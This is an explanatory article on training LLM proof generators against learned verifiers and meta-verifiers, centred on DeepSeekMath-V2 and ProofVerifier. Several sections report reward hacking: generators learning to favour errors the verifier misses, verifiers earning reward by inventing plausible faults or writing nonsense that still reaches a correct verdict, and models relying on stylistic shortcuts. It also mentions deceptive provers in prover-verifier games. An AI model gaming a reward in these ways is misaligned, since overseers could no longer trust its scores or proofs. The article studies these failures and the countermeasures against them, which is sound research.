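# Jointly Training Proof Generators with Learned Verifiers and Meta-Verifiers

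## Why training on proofs needs a learned judge

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows, in checkable steps, why a statement must be true. Large language models, programs that write text one fragment (a "token") at a time, can produce proofs, but these often have gaps. One way to improve them is to train two models together, a proof generator that writes proofs and a verifier that lists the faults it finds in each proof and gives it a mark, the proof score. The generator learns from these scores. Since the verifier can be wrong, some systems add a third model, the meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's criticisms. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example of the method, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest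 for school pupils.

### Learning from marks

A language model first learns to imitate human text by predicting the next token in a very large body of it. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own output. The model writes several answers to each problem, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A grader gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of higher-scoring answers slightly more probable and those of lower-scoring answers slightly less. These small changes add up over many thousands of problems. The model doesn't need to see a correct answer, as long as the grader can tell good attempts from bad ones.

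DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a version of this procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. It takes the reward, subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

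advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the generator writes four proofs of one theorem. The verifier gives each proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal errors.

| Proof | Proof score | Score minus mean (0.375) | Advantage (divided by 0.415) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.625 | +1.51 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.30 |
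| C | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |

Proof B becomes a little more probable although it contains errors, because most of its group was worse. If the other three proofs had all scored 1, the mean would have been 0.875 and the same mark of 0.5 would have given B an advantage of −1.73. If all four proofs get the same mark, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often draw many samples per problem because of this dependence on the group. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation. For example, *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained with groups of eight and only subtracted the mean.

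In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If a forty-line proof has one bad line, GRPO reinforces or discourages all forty lines equally, and the model can't identify the bad line from the score alone. Training therefore depends on the grader scoring the proof correctly.

### What a final answer leaves unchecked

The simplest grader is a program that compares the model's final answer with a stored correct one. Shao and colleagues note that this was enough for leading models to saturate contests such as the American AIME, where every answer is a whole number. Checking only the final answer has two weaknesses when the goal is a proof.

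First, a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. To simplify 16/64, a pupil might cancel the two 6s and get 1/4, which happens to be correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use that example to illustrate one of six kinds of unsound solution they found in the output of a small model trained on final answers alone. In the most common kind, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another, it tested a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declared it true for every n. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the model jumps from a muddled derivation to the correct result with no justification.

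To find out where the jumps came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The model apparently had some access to the answer without deriving it, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised part of its training text. A reward for the final answer reinforces this shortcut as much as it reinforces a derivation.

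Estimates of how often this happens vary with the model and the judge. *FAPO* (2025) puts the share of correct-answer attempts with flawed reasoning at 20% to 40% across several models, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) at 26% for one 7-billion-parameter model, with another language model as judge. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind correct answers from three models with similar final-answer accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy once the graders also required a valid proof, whereas only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 contained one. Final-answer accuracy therefore did not predict which model could write proofs, though the percentages in all these studies are a poor guide to current systems because the models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models did not solve the problem by themselves either.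 In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), final-answer accuracy rose steadily with model size, but the trend did not hold well once the steps also had to be valid.

According to *FAPO*, rewarding flawed successes helps a model improve quickly early in training but later keeps it stuck in unreliable habits.

The second weakness is that many theorems have no final answer. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the conclusion is already in the question, so a program that checked only the last line would give full marks to any text that ended by restating that conclusion.

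### Formal proofs and proofs for readers

Software can completely check formal proofs, in which every step is written in a computer language such as Lean or Isabelle. The software tests whether each step follows by fixed rules of logic, so a proof that passes is correct, at least for the statement as encoded. The result is an excellent reward for training because persuasive wording has no effect on it.

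A formal proof has to spell out much that mathematicians leave to the reader, and in 2025 models usually needed special training to write one. Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and natural-language proving on problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. The best formal model in their comparison solved under 19% of the benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing ordinary mathematical prose, solved almost 83% of the subset they graded. The comparison is from mid-2025, and formal provers were already improving. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate system, reached 50% on the same benchmark and, as Shao and colleagues report, solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems in formal language. Shao and colleagues also expect better natural-language proving to help formal proving, since an informal argument can guide the search for a formal one.

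Checking a natural-language proof takes judgment, because phrases such as "clearly" and "by the same argument" may skip a routine calculation or hide a gap. Human experts can do this, but slowly. Thirteen judges, most of them former olympiad contestants or close to it, took four weeks to grade the roughly 5,000 proofs in the *Open Proof Corpus*. *DeepSeekMath* used 144,000 training questions and sampled 64 solutions to each, so one pass over the questions produces about 9.2 million solutions. Grading that many proofs at the judges' pace would take about 140 years. Experts also make mistakes. When two of these judges graded the same proof, they agreed in 90.4% of cases, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge errs about one time in twenty.

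So the reader has to be a model, and it has to learn the job.

### One flawed proof, three models

Take the claim that every whole number from 8 upwards is a sum of 3s and 5s. A generator might write this proof by induction:

> The claim holds for 8, since 8 = 3 + 5. Suppose it holds for n. In the sum for n, replace one 5 by two 3s. The total rises by 1, so the claim holds for n + 1. Hence it holds for every number from 8 upwards.

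The claim is true and the prose is smooth, but a case is missing. The replacement needs a 5 to replace, and 9 can only be written as 3 + 3 + 3. The argument gets from 8 to 9 and stops there. (The repair is short: a sum without 5s contains at least three 3s, and replacing three 3s by two 5s also raises the total by 1.)

The verifier reads the problem and the proof, then writes a proof analysis, which lists faults and ends with a proof score. A good analysis here would report that the inductive step covers only sums containing a 5, that 9 has no such sum, and that the proof therefore establishes nothing beyond 9, and it would give a score of 0. A lenient marker could argue for 0.5, because one more sentence repairs the proof. Borderline cases like this are part of why the verifier's task is hard to specify.

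The meta-verifier takes the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether the reported fault is really in the proof and whether it justifies the score. It should approve the analysis above. A different analysis might give the same score of 0 on the ground that 8 is not a sum of 3s and 5s. That fault is invented, since 8 = 3 + 5, but a check on the score alone would miss it because the score is correct.

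The opposite error is a false acceptance, in which the analysis finds no errors in a flawed proof and gives it a 1. The true negative rate is the share of flawed proofs that a verifier rejects, so a verifier that rejects 80 of 100 flawed proofs has a true negative rate of 80% and makes 20 false acceptances. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a verifier that accepts every proof is right most of the time when most proofs are sound.

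*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in proofs and solutions by three leading models of the time, then tested 29 models as verifiers on those steps. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores for Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used open model, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the incorrect ones. Such a verifier would be nearly useless as a source of rewards, because it would reward the proof above, with its missing case, almost as reliably as a complete one. Even a much better verifier misses some errors, and a generator can learn to favour those errors because they earn full marks, a problem known as exploitation or reward hacking.

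### Is judging easier than producing?

Training one model on another's marks makes sense only if the marker can recognise work better than the generator usually produces. The name for this difference is the generation-verification gap: a model, or a person, can often judge a solution more reliably than produce one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace this computational form of the gap to the distinction between P and NP in computer science, that is, between problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. (They treat the gaps in factual recall and in matters of taste as separate phenomena.)

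Checking an answer is not guaranteed to be easier than producing one. Whether P and NP differ is an open question, though most computer scientists expect that they do. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when a problem has many correct answers. For example, anyone can draw two networks that differ in structure, but no known method can always determine quickly whether an arbitrary pair differs. Natural-language proofs are somewhat similar. A theorem may have many valid proofs, and the generator needs only one, but the verifier has to assess any text it receives, including a proof with a subtle error on the third page.

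Whether models can verify proofs better than they generate them is an empirical question, and the evidence in 2025 was mixed. On 292 proofs from the *Open Proof Corpus*, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the rate at which the human judges agreed with each other. The older GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time, which is worse than rejecting every proof, since 64% of them were wrong. Shao and colleagues found that training on final answers does not by itself teach models to verify proofs, because models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. They regard the lack of a gap between verification and generation in natural-language proving as the obstacle to further progress, and they aim to create one by training the verifier directly.

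### From prover-verifier games to the training loop

Training a writer against a learned checker predates these systems. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues had an untrusted "prover" network try to convince a verifier of a given answer, true or not, on small algorithmic tasks. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues extended the game to language models and grade-school mathematics, with a prover that alternated between helpful and deceptive roles. Both groups trained the verifier on ground-truth labels, and a later variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), still uses problems with known answers. A new proof of an olympiad theorem has no such label until someone has judged it.

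DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with human labels and then tries to replace them with automated ones. Mathematicians score a first set of proofs, and the verifier trains to reproduce their scores while the meta-verifier checks its reasons. The generator then trains by GRPO, with a reward based mainly on the proof score. As the generator improves, its errors become less obvious, and the verifier may miss them in a single reading, so it needs to train on these harder proofs next. Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on each new proof, use meta-verification to discard invented faults, label the proof based on the faults that remain, and retrain the verifier on the result. The retrained verifier then scores the generator's next round of proofs.

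## Training a verifier to score proofs

A verifier can learn to score proofs by the same procedure that teaches a generator to write them, provided each training proof already has a reliable score. Shao and colleagues therefore started by collecting problems, proofs and expert scores. They downloaded 17,503 problems from the contest collections of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, prioritizing olympiads, national team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof.

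A variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, a general reasoning model, wrote the candidate proofs. Its first attempts were short and error-prone because it had no special training in theorem proving, so the researchers prompted it to revise each proof over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs across areas such as algebra and number theory. Each training example consists of a problem, a proof and an expert score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

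### The scoring instructions

The verifier reads the problem, the proof, and a fixed set of instructions, but no reference solution. Under these instructions, a proof scores 0 if it contains a fatal error, fails to address the question, or leaves out something essential. If the problem asks for a value, the solution must state the value and prove that it is correct.

The instructions also require the proof analysis to cover the key steps and any steps the verifier doubted. If a doubted step is correct, the verifier must explain its doubt and why the step holds. If a step is wrong, the verifier must explain the error and how it affects the rest of the proof.

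Under DeepSeek's rule on citations, a proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result. If that proof is missing or faulty, the verifier scores the answer by the usual criteria, but "definitely not with a score of 1". This stops a model from earning full marks by citing a result it should prove. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a model's answer to a problem about the greatest common divisors of two expressions. The answer cites "a theorem by E.J. Cohn" that is almost exactly the statement to be proved. The paper lists this theorem among results that are hard to find, if they exist at all. The rule lets a verifier refuse full marks without knowing whether the theorem exists.

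Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used a different standard for correctness in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They reused a prompt that Dekoninck and colleagues had written for model judges. Under this prompt, a proof may cite any theorem famous enough to have a Wikipedia article, and it is correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a contest. The label "correct" therefore means something somewhat different in each collection of proofs, which matters when researchers train a verifier on one collection and test it on another.

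### The score reward

Shao and colleagues trained the verifier with this reward:

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains a fixed opening phrase for the evaluation and a score in the required place, and 0 otherwise. It only checks that the verifier has written an analysis and a score. The other term measures how close the predicted score is to the expert's. For a correctly formatted response, the possible rewards are:

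| Expert score | Verifier predicts 1 | Verifier predicts 0.5 | Verifier predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The table shows two properties of the reward. First, the middle score is a safe choice when the verifier is uncertain. Suppose the expert score is 1 with probability 45%, 0.5 with probability 10% and 0 with probability 45%. Predicting either extreme earns an average reward of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 earns 0.55. Predicting 1 is best only if the probability that the expert gave a 1 is above one half. Second, the reward is symmetric, so accepting a fatally flawed proof is penalized as much as rejecting a perfect one, although a false acceptance later trains the generator to repeat the flaw.

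### The right score for an invented reason

The reward depends on the score at the end of the analysis and ignores the faults listed before it. Take the flawed induction proof about sums of 3s and 5s, which fails because 9 = 3 + 3 + 3 contains no 5 to replace. Suppose the expert gave it 0 and the verifier writes four analyses of it. GRPO compares their rewards, which have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.415:

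| What the analysis reports | Predicted score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step fails at 9, which is fatal | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| 8 is not a sum of 3s and 5s (an invented fault) | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| The step fails at 9, which is a minor omission | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | −1.51 |

The analysis with the invented fault gets the same full reward as the one that found the real gap. Training thus reinforces the invented fault and discourages the third analysis, which found the real gap but judged it too leniently.

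Shao and colleagues called this loophole a critical vulnerability. A verifier loses reward if it invents a serious fault in a proof that experts scored 1 and lowers its score, but when the proof is flawed, it can earn the reward for a correct low score whatever faults it cites. It could therefore learn to recognise what weak proofs generally look like and add plausible criticism. A generator that tried to repair its proof using such criticism would be working on the wrong line.

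DeepSeek addressed this by multiplying the reward by a meta-verifier's score for the verifier's criticisms. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead has the verifier label every numbered step as correct or incorrect and then give a verdict on the whole proof. The reward is 0.7 times a step score plus 0.3 times the accuracy of the verdict. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the verifier recognised, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it caught.

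Suppose a ten-step proof has one error, in step 7, and the verifier rejects the proof but marks only step 3 as wrong. It has accepted eight of the nine correct steps and missed the incorrect one, so the step score is 8/9 × 0 = 0. The total reward is only 0.3, even though the verdict is right. Marking only step 7 as wrong would give a reward of 1. The reward still doesn't depend on whether the verifier rejected step 7 for the right reason, and it requires a label for every step, whereas DeepSeek's experts only had to give one score per proof.

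### Human labels and what models learn from them

The *Open Proof Corpus*, the human-labelled predecessor of DeepSeek's data, contains proofs from six models covering 1,010 problems. Judges recruited by Dekoninck and colleagues marked each proof as correct or incorrect and added a short justification. About 43% were correct. The researchers used part of the corpus to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge proofs, using GRPO with the human labels as ground truth. Its accuracy on held-out proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. A majority vote over five attempts raised it to 88.1%, equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same voting.

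Part of this large gain from roughly 3,000 training proofs may have little to do with mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tried to predict the corpus's labels without reading the arguments. Their crudest rule labeled a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle". It labeled any other proof correct if it contained a row of three hyphens, and incorrect if it didn't. They report that this rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on a numerical summary of each problem and proof reached 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

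A verifier trained on such data could learn the same shortcuts. To test for this, Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the corpus, rewarding it for matching the human labels, and evaluated it on two other datasets. One had 204 contest proofs with more reliable labels. The other had solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On this second set, a judge that accepted every solution would be right half the time, and superficial cues such as the topic or the author would not help it.

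The table compares results for two prompts, one from Dekoninck and colleagues and a stricter one that requires rigorous justification of every step. Each result is based on a majority vote of five runs.

| Prompt and training | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 99.96% | 60.4% |
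| Dekoninck prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% |
| Strict prompt, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% |

With the more lenient prompt, training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were correct. But the strict prompt achieved about the same share without training, and the gain on numerical answers was within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mainly learned how strict to be and how to spot bad style, such as missing justifications, rather than how to check the mathematics. Results on a further set of 429 graded proofs are some evidence against this. The trained model accepted 66% of the correct proofs, compared with 56% for the untrained model under the strict prompt, and its acceptances were almost as reliable.

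Asking for a separate verdict on each step didn't solve the problem. When a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted a proof only if every step passed, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 79% to 36%.

Strong general models also accepted wrong proofs of hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of the two hardest problems they took from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A much weaker model had written the proofs, and all 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments fixed this. If almost all of a generator's proofs for a problem are wrong, even a modest rate of false acceptance means most of the top marks go to wrong proofs.

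### ProofVerifier's machine-labelled corpus

Yang and colleagues, based mainly at Peking University, wanted more proofs, and more varied ones, than experts could label individually. Their corpus of 20,904 examples draws on several contests, four generator models and several ways of producing a proof. They had models prove theorems from scratch, rephrase reference solutions, and fill in key steps that had been hidden from a solution. The last method tends to produce subtle errors, because the argument around the bad step is sound.

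To label the proofs, Yang and colleagues collected five judgments of each one: three from DeepSeek-R1, one from GPT-5-mini and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept a proof only if all five agreed. Human checkers then audited samples from each slice, meaning all proofs that share a source, a method and a generator model. Agreement between the models and the checkers had to reach 75% in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. The researchers discarded any slice that failed a round. They accepted 18 of 30 slices, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The audit took under 100 hours of human work, compared with their estimate of at least 1,200 hours for labelling everything by hand.

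The rejected slices show why unanimity among models isn't enough. One slice contained reference solutions from the US olympiad that GPT-5-mini had rephrased. The model judges unanimously rejected 13 of the proofs that people checked, but the people agreed with only four of those rejections.

The filter removes every proof on which the judges disagree, and these are likely to be the borderline cases from which a verifier could learn most. The verifier can also still rely on some shortcuts. Style alone predicts the label for about a quarter of the examples, because the corpus includes 3,688 reference solutions, all labelled correct, and 1,489 deliberately empty or evasive proofs, all labelled incorrect.

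### Keeping the training stable

ProofVerifier gives only a verdict of correct or incorrect, and its training reward depends on whether that verdict matches the label. Random guessing would be right about half the time on balanced data, so faulty behavior can earn rewards early in training. Yang and colleagues describe two ways this went wrong.

The first involves length. Early in training, the verifier tends to accept proofs, and an acceptance is usually short, while a rejection needs a longer text to locate the flaw. GRPO in its original form gives every response the same total weight, however long it is, which concentrates the weight of a short response on few tokens. This strongly reinforces a lucky, superficial "correct". A variant called DAPO gives every token in the group the same weight, but then long responses dominate, and the verifier learns to ramble. Yang and colleagues mixed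 the two:

token weight = 0.6 / (number of responses × own length) + 0.4 / (total length of all responses)

For a group of only two responses, one with 200 tokens and one with 1,800, the rules divide the total weight as follows:

| Rule | Weight of the short response | Weight of the long response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50% | 50% |
| DAPO | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced token weighting | 34% | 66% |

In their comparison, the GRPO rule led to nearly empty analyses and the DAPO rule led to excessively long ones. The reward under GRPO still looked good as the analyses shrank, so the reward curve alone would not have shown the failure.

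The other problem was that the verifier could write nonsense and still reach a correct verdict. In one example from the paper, it repeated itself about the required output format, asserted vaguely that step 4 contained a wrong derivation, and correctly rejected the proof. Once such text earned rewards, the model produced more of it and often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps. Yang and colleagues added a "fluency judge", another model (DeepSeek-V3.1) that looked for repetition, loops and abrupt conclusions, and they withheld the reward from any response it flagged. The judge flagged between 0.6% and 2% of responses in a sampled stretch of training, and it lengthened training by about 20%. It doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis with an invented fault still earns the full reward.

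With both measures in place, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. Accuracy rose at all three model sizes, including on ProofBench, a set of expert-graded contest proofs:

| Model size (parameters) | Own test set | *Open Proof Corpus* | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 67.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 59.8% → 68.5% |
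| 32 billion | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% | 56.9% → 69.4% |

Yang and colleagues' test set has 238 proofs with human labels, including some on which the model judges had disagreed. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the *Open Proof Corpus* scored 64.6% there, below the model from which both verifiers started, but it beat ProofVerifier's smallest version by 82.0% to 75.7% on the *Open Proof Corpus* itself. Each verifier did better than the other on proofs like those it had trained on. Yang and colleagues also had a model rewrite their test proofs in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article. On the rewritten proofs, their 8-billion-parameter verifier beat its starting model by between 1.5 and 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 on the originals, so some of what it had learned may depend on style.

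This verifier was also still more lenient than its overall accuracy suggests. The published results for three types of error imply that the 8-billion-parameter version accepted about 43% of the flawed proofs in the test set, down from 56% before training. A generator trained with it as the reward would have been rewarded for about the same share of its flawed proofs.

### Three levels or eight

DeepSeek's scale has three levels and ProofVerifier's has two, whereas olympiad judges usually give whole marks from 0 to 7. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) argue for the finer 0-to-7 scale in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They created ProofBench, in which experts used that scale to mark 435 model-written proofs of 145 contest problems, with a marking scheme for each problem.

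One of these schemes, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that the roots therefore cannot all be real and distinct. A proof that stops after the counting argument gets at most 3. On DeepSeek's scale it would probably get 0 for a severe omission, the same as a proof that makes no progress.

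This loss of detail can stop learning. Suppose a generator writes four incomplete proofs that deserve 0, 1, 3 and 3 points out of 7. If the three-level verifier gives all of them 0, every advantage is zero. On the finer scale, the advantages are −1.35, −0.58, +0.96 and +0.96, and the generator learns to favour the attempts that got further. There is evidence that this matters in a related field, writing programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares an all-or-nothing reward with one that also counts how many of the required conditions a program satisfies. The all-or-nothing reward led to 71.0% of code-generation tasks being solved, compared with 93.5% for the partial-credit reward. When the task was to repair existing proofs, the results differed by only 1.5 percentage points. Partial credit is easier to trust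 in that setting, because software checks each condition.

For natural-language proofs, the evidence that scoring on a scale works better than a correct/incorrect verdict is mixed, and it comes from choosing among finished proofs. Ma and colleagues had graders pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs picked by the best grader an average mark of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. But the better grader also had a reference solution, a marking scheme and the median of five runs, so the scale accounts for only part of the difference. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for seven-point grading when the aim was to pick a fully correct proof. It did better only when they counted partial marks, which suggests that it mainly helps to find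 the best of the incorrect proofs.

A finer scale is also harder to apply. Human experts were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the ProofBench proofs that more than one of them marked. OpenAI's o3 differed from the expert mark by 0.96 points on average when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and by 1.68 points without them. Ma and colleagues report that, without these materials, o3 overrated weak proofs by 1.7 points on average and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with them.

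Adding a constant to every mark for a problem would be harmless because, as *QED-Nano* (2026) points out in its comparison of graders, GRPO uses only the differences between proofs' marks, which stay the same. Overrating weak proofs and underrating strong ones brings their marks closer together, so random errors can more easily reverse their order. DeepSeek wanted a verifier that could eventually judge proofs of open problems, which have no reference solution or marking scheme, and without these a verifier may be unable to use the extra levels reliably.

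## Checking the verifier's criticisms with a meta-verifier

Meta-verification checks whether the faults reported in a proof analysis exist and justify the score it gives. A second verifier would instead read the proof from the beginning and score it independently, so it might find a fault that the first verifier missed. Under DeepSeek's instructions, the meta-verifier doesn't need to solve the problem or strictly assess whether the proof is correct.

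Given the flawed induction proof about sums of 3s and 5s, one verifier might report that the inductive step fails at 9, while another finds no faults. You can't tell from their scores alone which verifier is right. A meta-verifier only has to test the reported fault, by checking that no sum of 3s and 5s that equals 9 includes a 5.

### Training on expert-marked analyses

Shao and colleagues started from a verifier trained only on expert proof scores. Mathematicians gave each of a set of its analyses a quality score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the meta-verifier on these examples. It summarizes the problems it finds in an analysis and predicts the quality score. Its reward has the same form as the verifier's first reward, but uses the expert's quality score instead of the proof score.

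Next, they trained the verifier again with a new reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

R_format and R_score are the format and score terms of the verifier's first reward, and R_meta is the quality score that the meta-verifier gives the analysis. The new reward multiplies the three terms, so it is zero if any of them is zero. If it added them instead, a verifier could invent a fault and still earn reward for a correct score.

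This stage also used the expert-marked analyses as training data, so the same model learned both to write analyses and to check them.

### The marking rules

The meta-verifier is instructed to reread the proof and check that the analysis describes the steps accurately. It then examines each reported fault, which the instructions describe as the most important part of the task. A fault counts as valid only if it exists and the analysis explains it accurately. For example, an analysis might correctly report that the induction breaks at 9 but wrongly explain that 9 is not a sum of 3s and 5s. Because 9 = 3 + 3 + 3, the objection is invalid even though the gap is real.

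The quality score then follows from these rules:

- If every reported fault is invalid, the analysis gets 0.
- If some faults are valid and others are not, it gets 0.5.
- If every fault is valid, it gets 1, unless the proof score doesn't match the faults or the wording is inaccurate, in which case it gets 0.5.
- If the analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier must treat its judgment of errors as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Such an analysis normally gets 1.

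The last rule follows from the task's narrow definition. The meta-verifier does not evaluate praise for a proof, so it never has to check whether an analysis missed something.

The table shows the resulting rewards for two flawed proofs, one the expert scored 0 and one scored 0.5. These values hold if the format is correct and the meta-verifier applies its rules without mistakes.

| Proof analysis | R_meta | R_V if the expert score is 0 | R_V if the expert score is 0.5 |
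|---|---|---|---|
| Right score, all reported faults valid | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Right score, some reported faults invalid | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Right score, all reported faults invalid | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Valid faults, but a score that is wrong by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| No faults reported, score of 1 | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

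The third row closes the loophole in the original reward, which has a large effect on training. In the earlier group of four analyses of the induction proof, the advantage of the analysis that invents a fault falls from +0.90 to −0.76, while the advantage of the one that finds the real gap rises from +0.90 to +1.68.

The last row shows that only R_score penalizes a missed fault. When the proof is fatally flawed, this penalty reduces the reward to zero. When the proof has only minor errors, an analysis that misses them all still gets 0.5, the same reward as one that finds the real error, gives the correct score and adds one mistaken objection. An analysis that gives such a proof the correct score for entirely wrong reasons gets zero, which is less than it would get for missing the errors.

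This raises the confidence the verifier needs to justify reporting a minor error. Suppose a proof has one possible minor error, and the verifier estimates a 60% chance that it is real. The expert score is 0.5 if the error is real and 1 if it is not. Under the original reward, reporting the error earns 0.8 on average and not reporting it earns 0.7. Under R_V, reporting earns only 0.6 because a false alarm now earns nothing, while not reporting still earns 0.7. The verifier should now report the error only if the chance that it is real exceeds two thirds, compared with one half before. For a possible fatal error, the threshold remains one half because a false alarm already earned nothing.

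The reward doesn't encourage a complete list of faults either. Once a verifier has reported one real fault that justifies the score, adding another valid objection doesn't change its reward, and adding an invalid one halves it. Its best strategy is therefore to report only the fault it is most certain of. A generator that uses the analysis to revise its proof would then have to discover the remaining faults in later rounds. But if a verifier has already mixed one invalid objection with a valid one, adding four more invalid ones doesn't reduce its reward any further.

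### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

The average quality score of the verifier's analyses on proofs held out from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after Shao and colleagues added R_meta. The verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

Quite different changes could have produced the same improvement in the average. The share of imperfect analyses would have fallen from 30% to 8% if each had scored 0.5, or from 15% to 4% if each had scored 0. The average also includes analyses that report no faults, which normally get full marks under the rules. If those made up half, for example, the average score of the analyses that did report faults would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

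The more serious problem is that the meta-verifier itself produced these quality scores. The verifier was trained to raise these scores, so part of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates, not from more accurate ones. Testing on held-out proofs shows that the verifier didn't just memorize its training examples, but it doesn't remove any bias in the meta-verifier. The stable score accuracy is somewhat reassuring, because a verifier that had stopped reporting faults in flawed proofs would have predicted their scores less accurately. However, the verifier could still have raised its average quality score by reporting fewer faults per proof.

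Shao and colleagues don't report results on a set of new analyses marked by mathematicians, which would have settled the question. They also don't report how often the meta-verifier agrees with experts, or how well a generator performs if its verifier is trained without meta-verification. Their results show that the analyses improved by the meta-verifier's standard, but not how much this improvement contributed to the final system's proofs.

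### A meta-verifier that sees the expert's analysis

A different kind of meta-verifier can penalize missed faults, but it needs an expert analysis of every proof. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one for university mathematics in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. Their VerifierBench has 888 model-written proofs for problems from textbooks, undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams and a Chinese student contest. For each proof, experts with PhD-level training recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and the reasons for their judgment.

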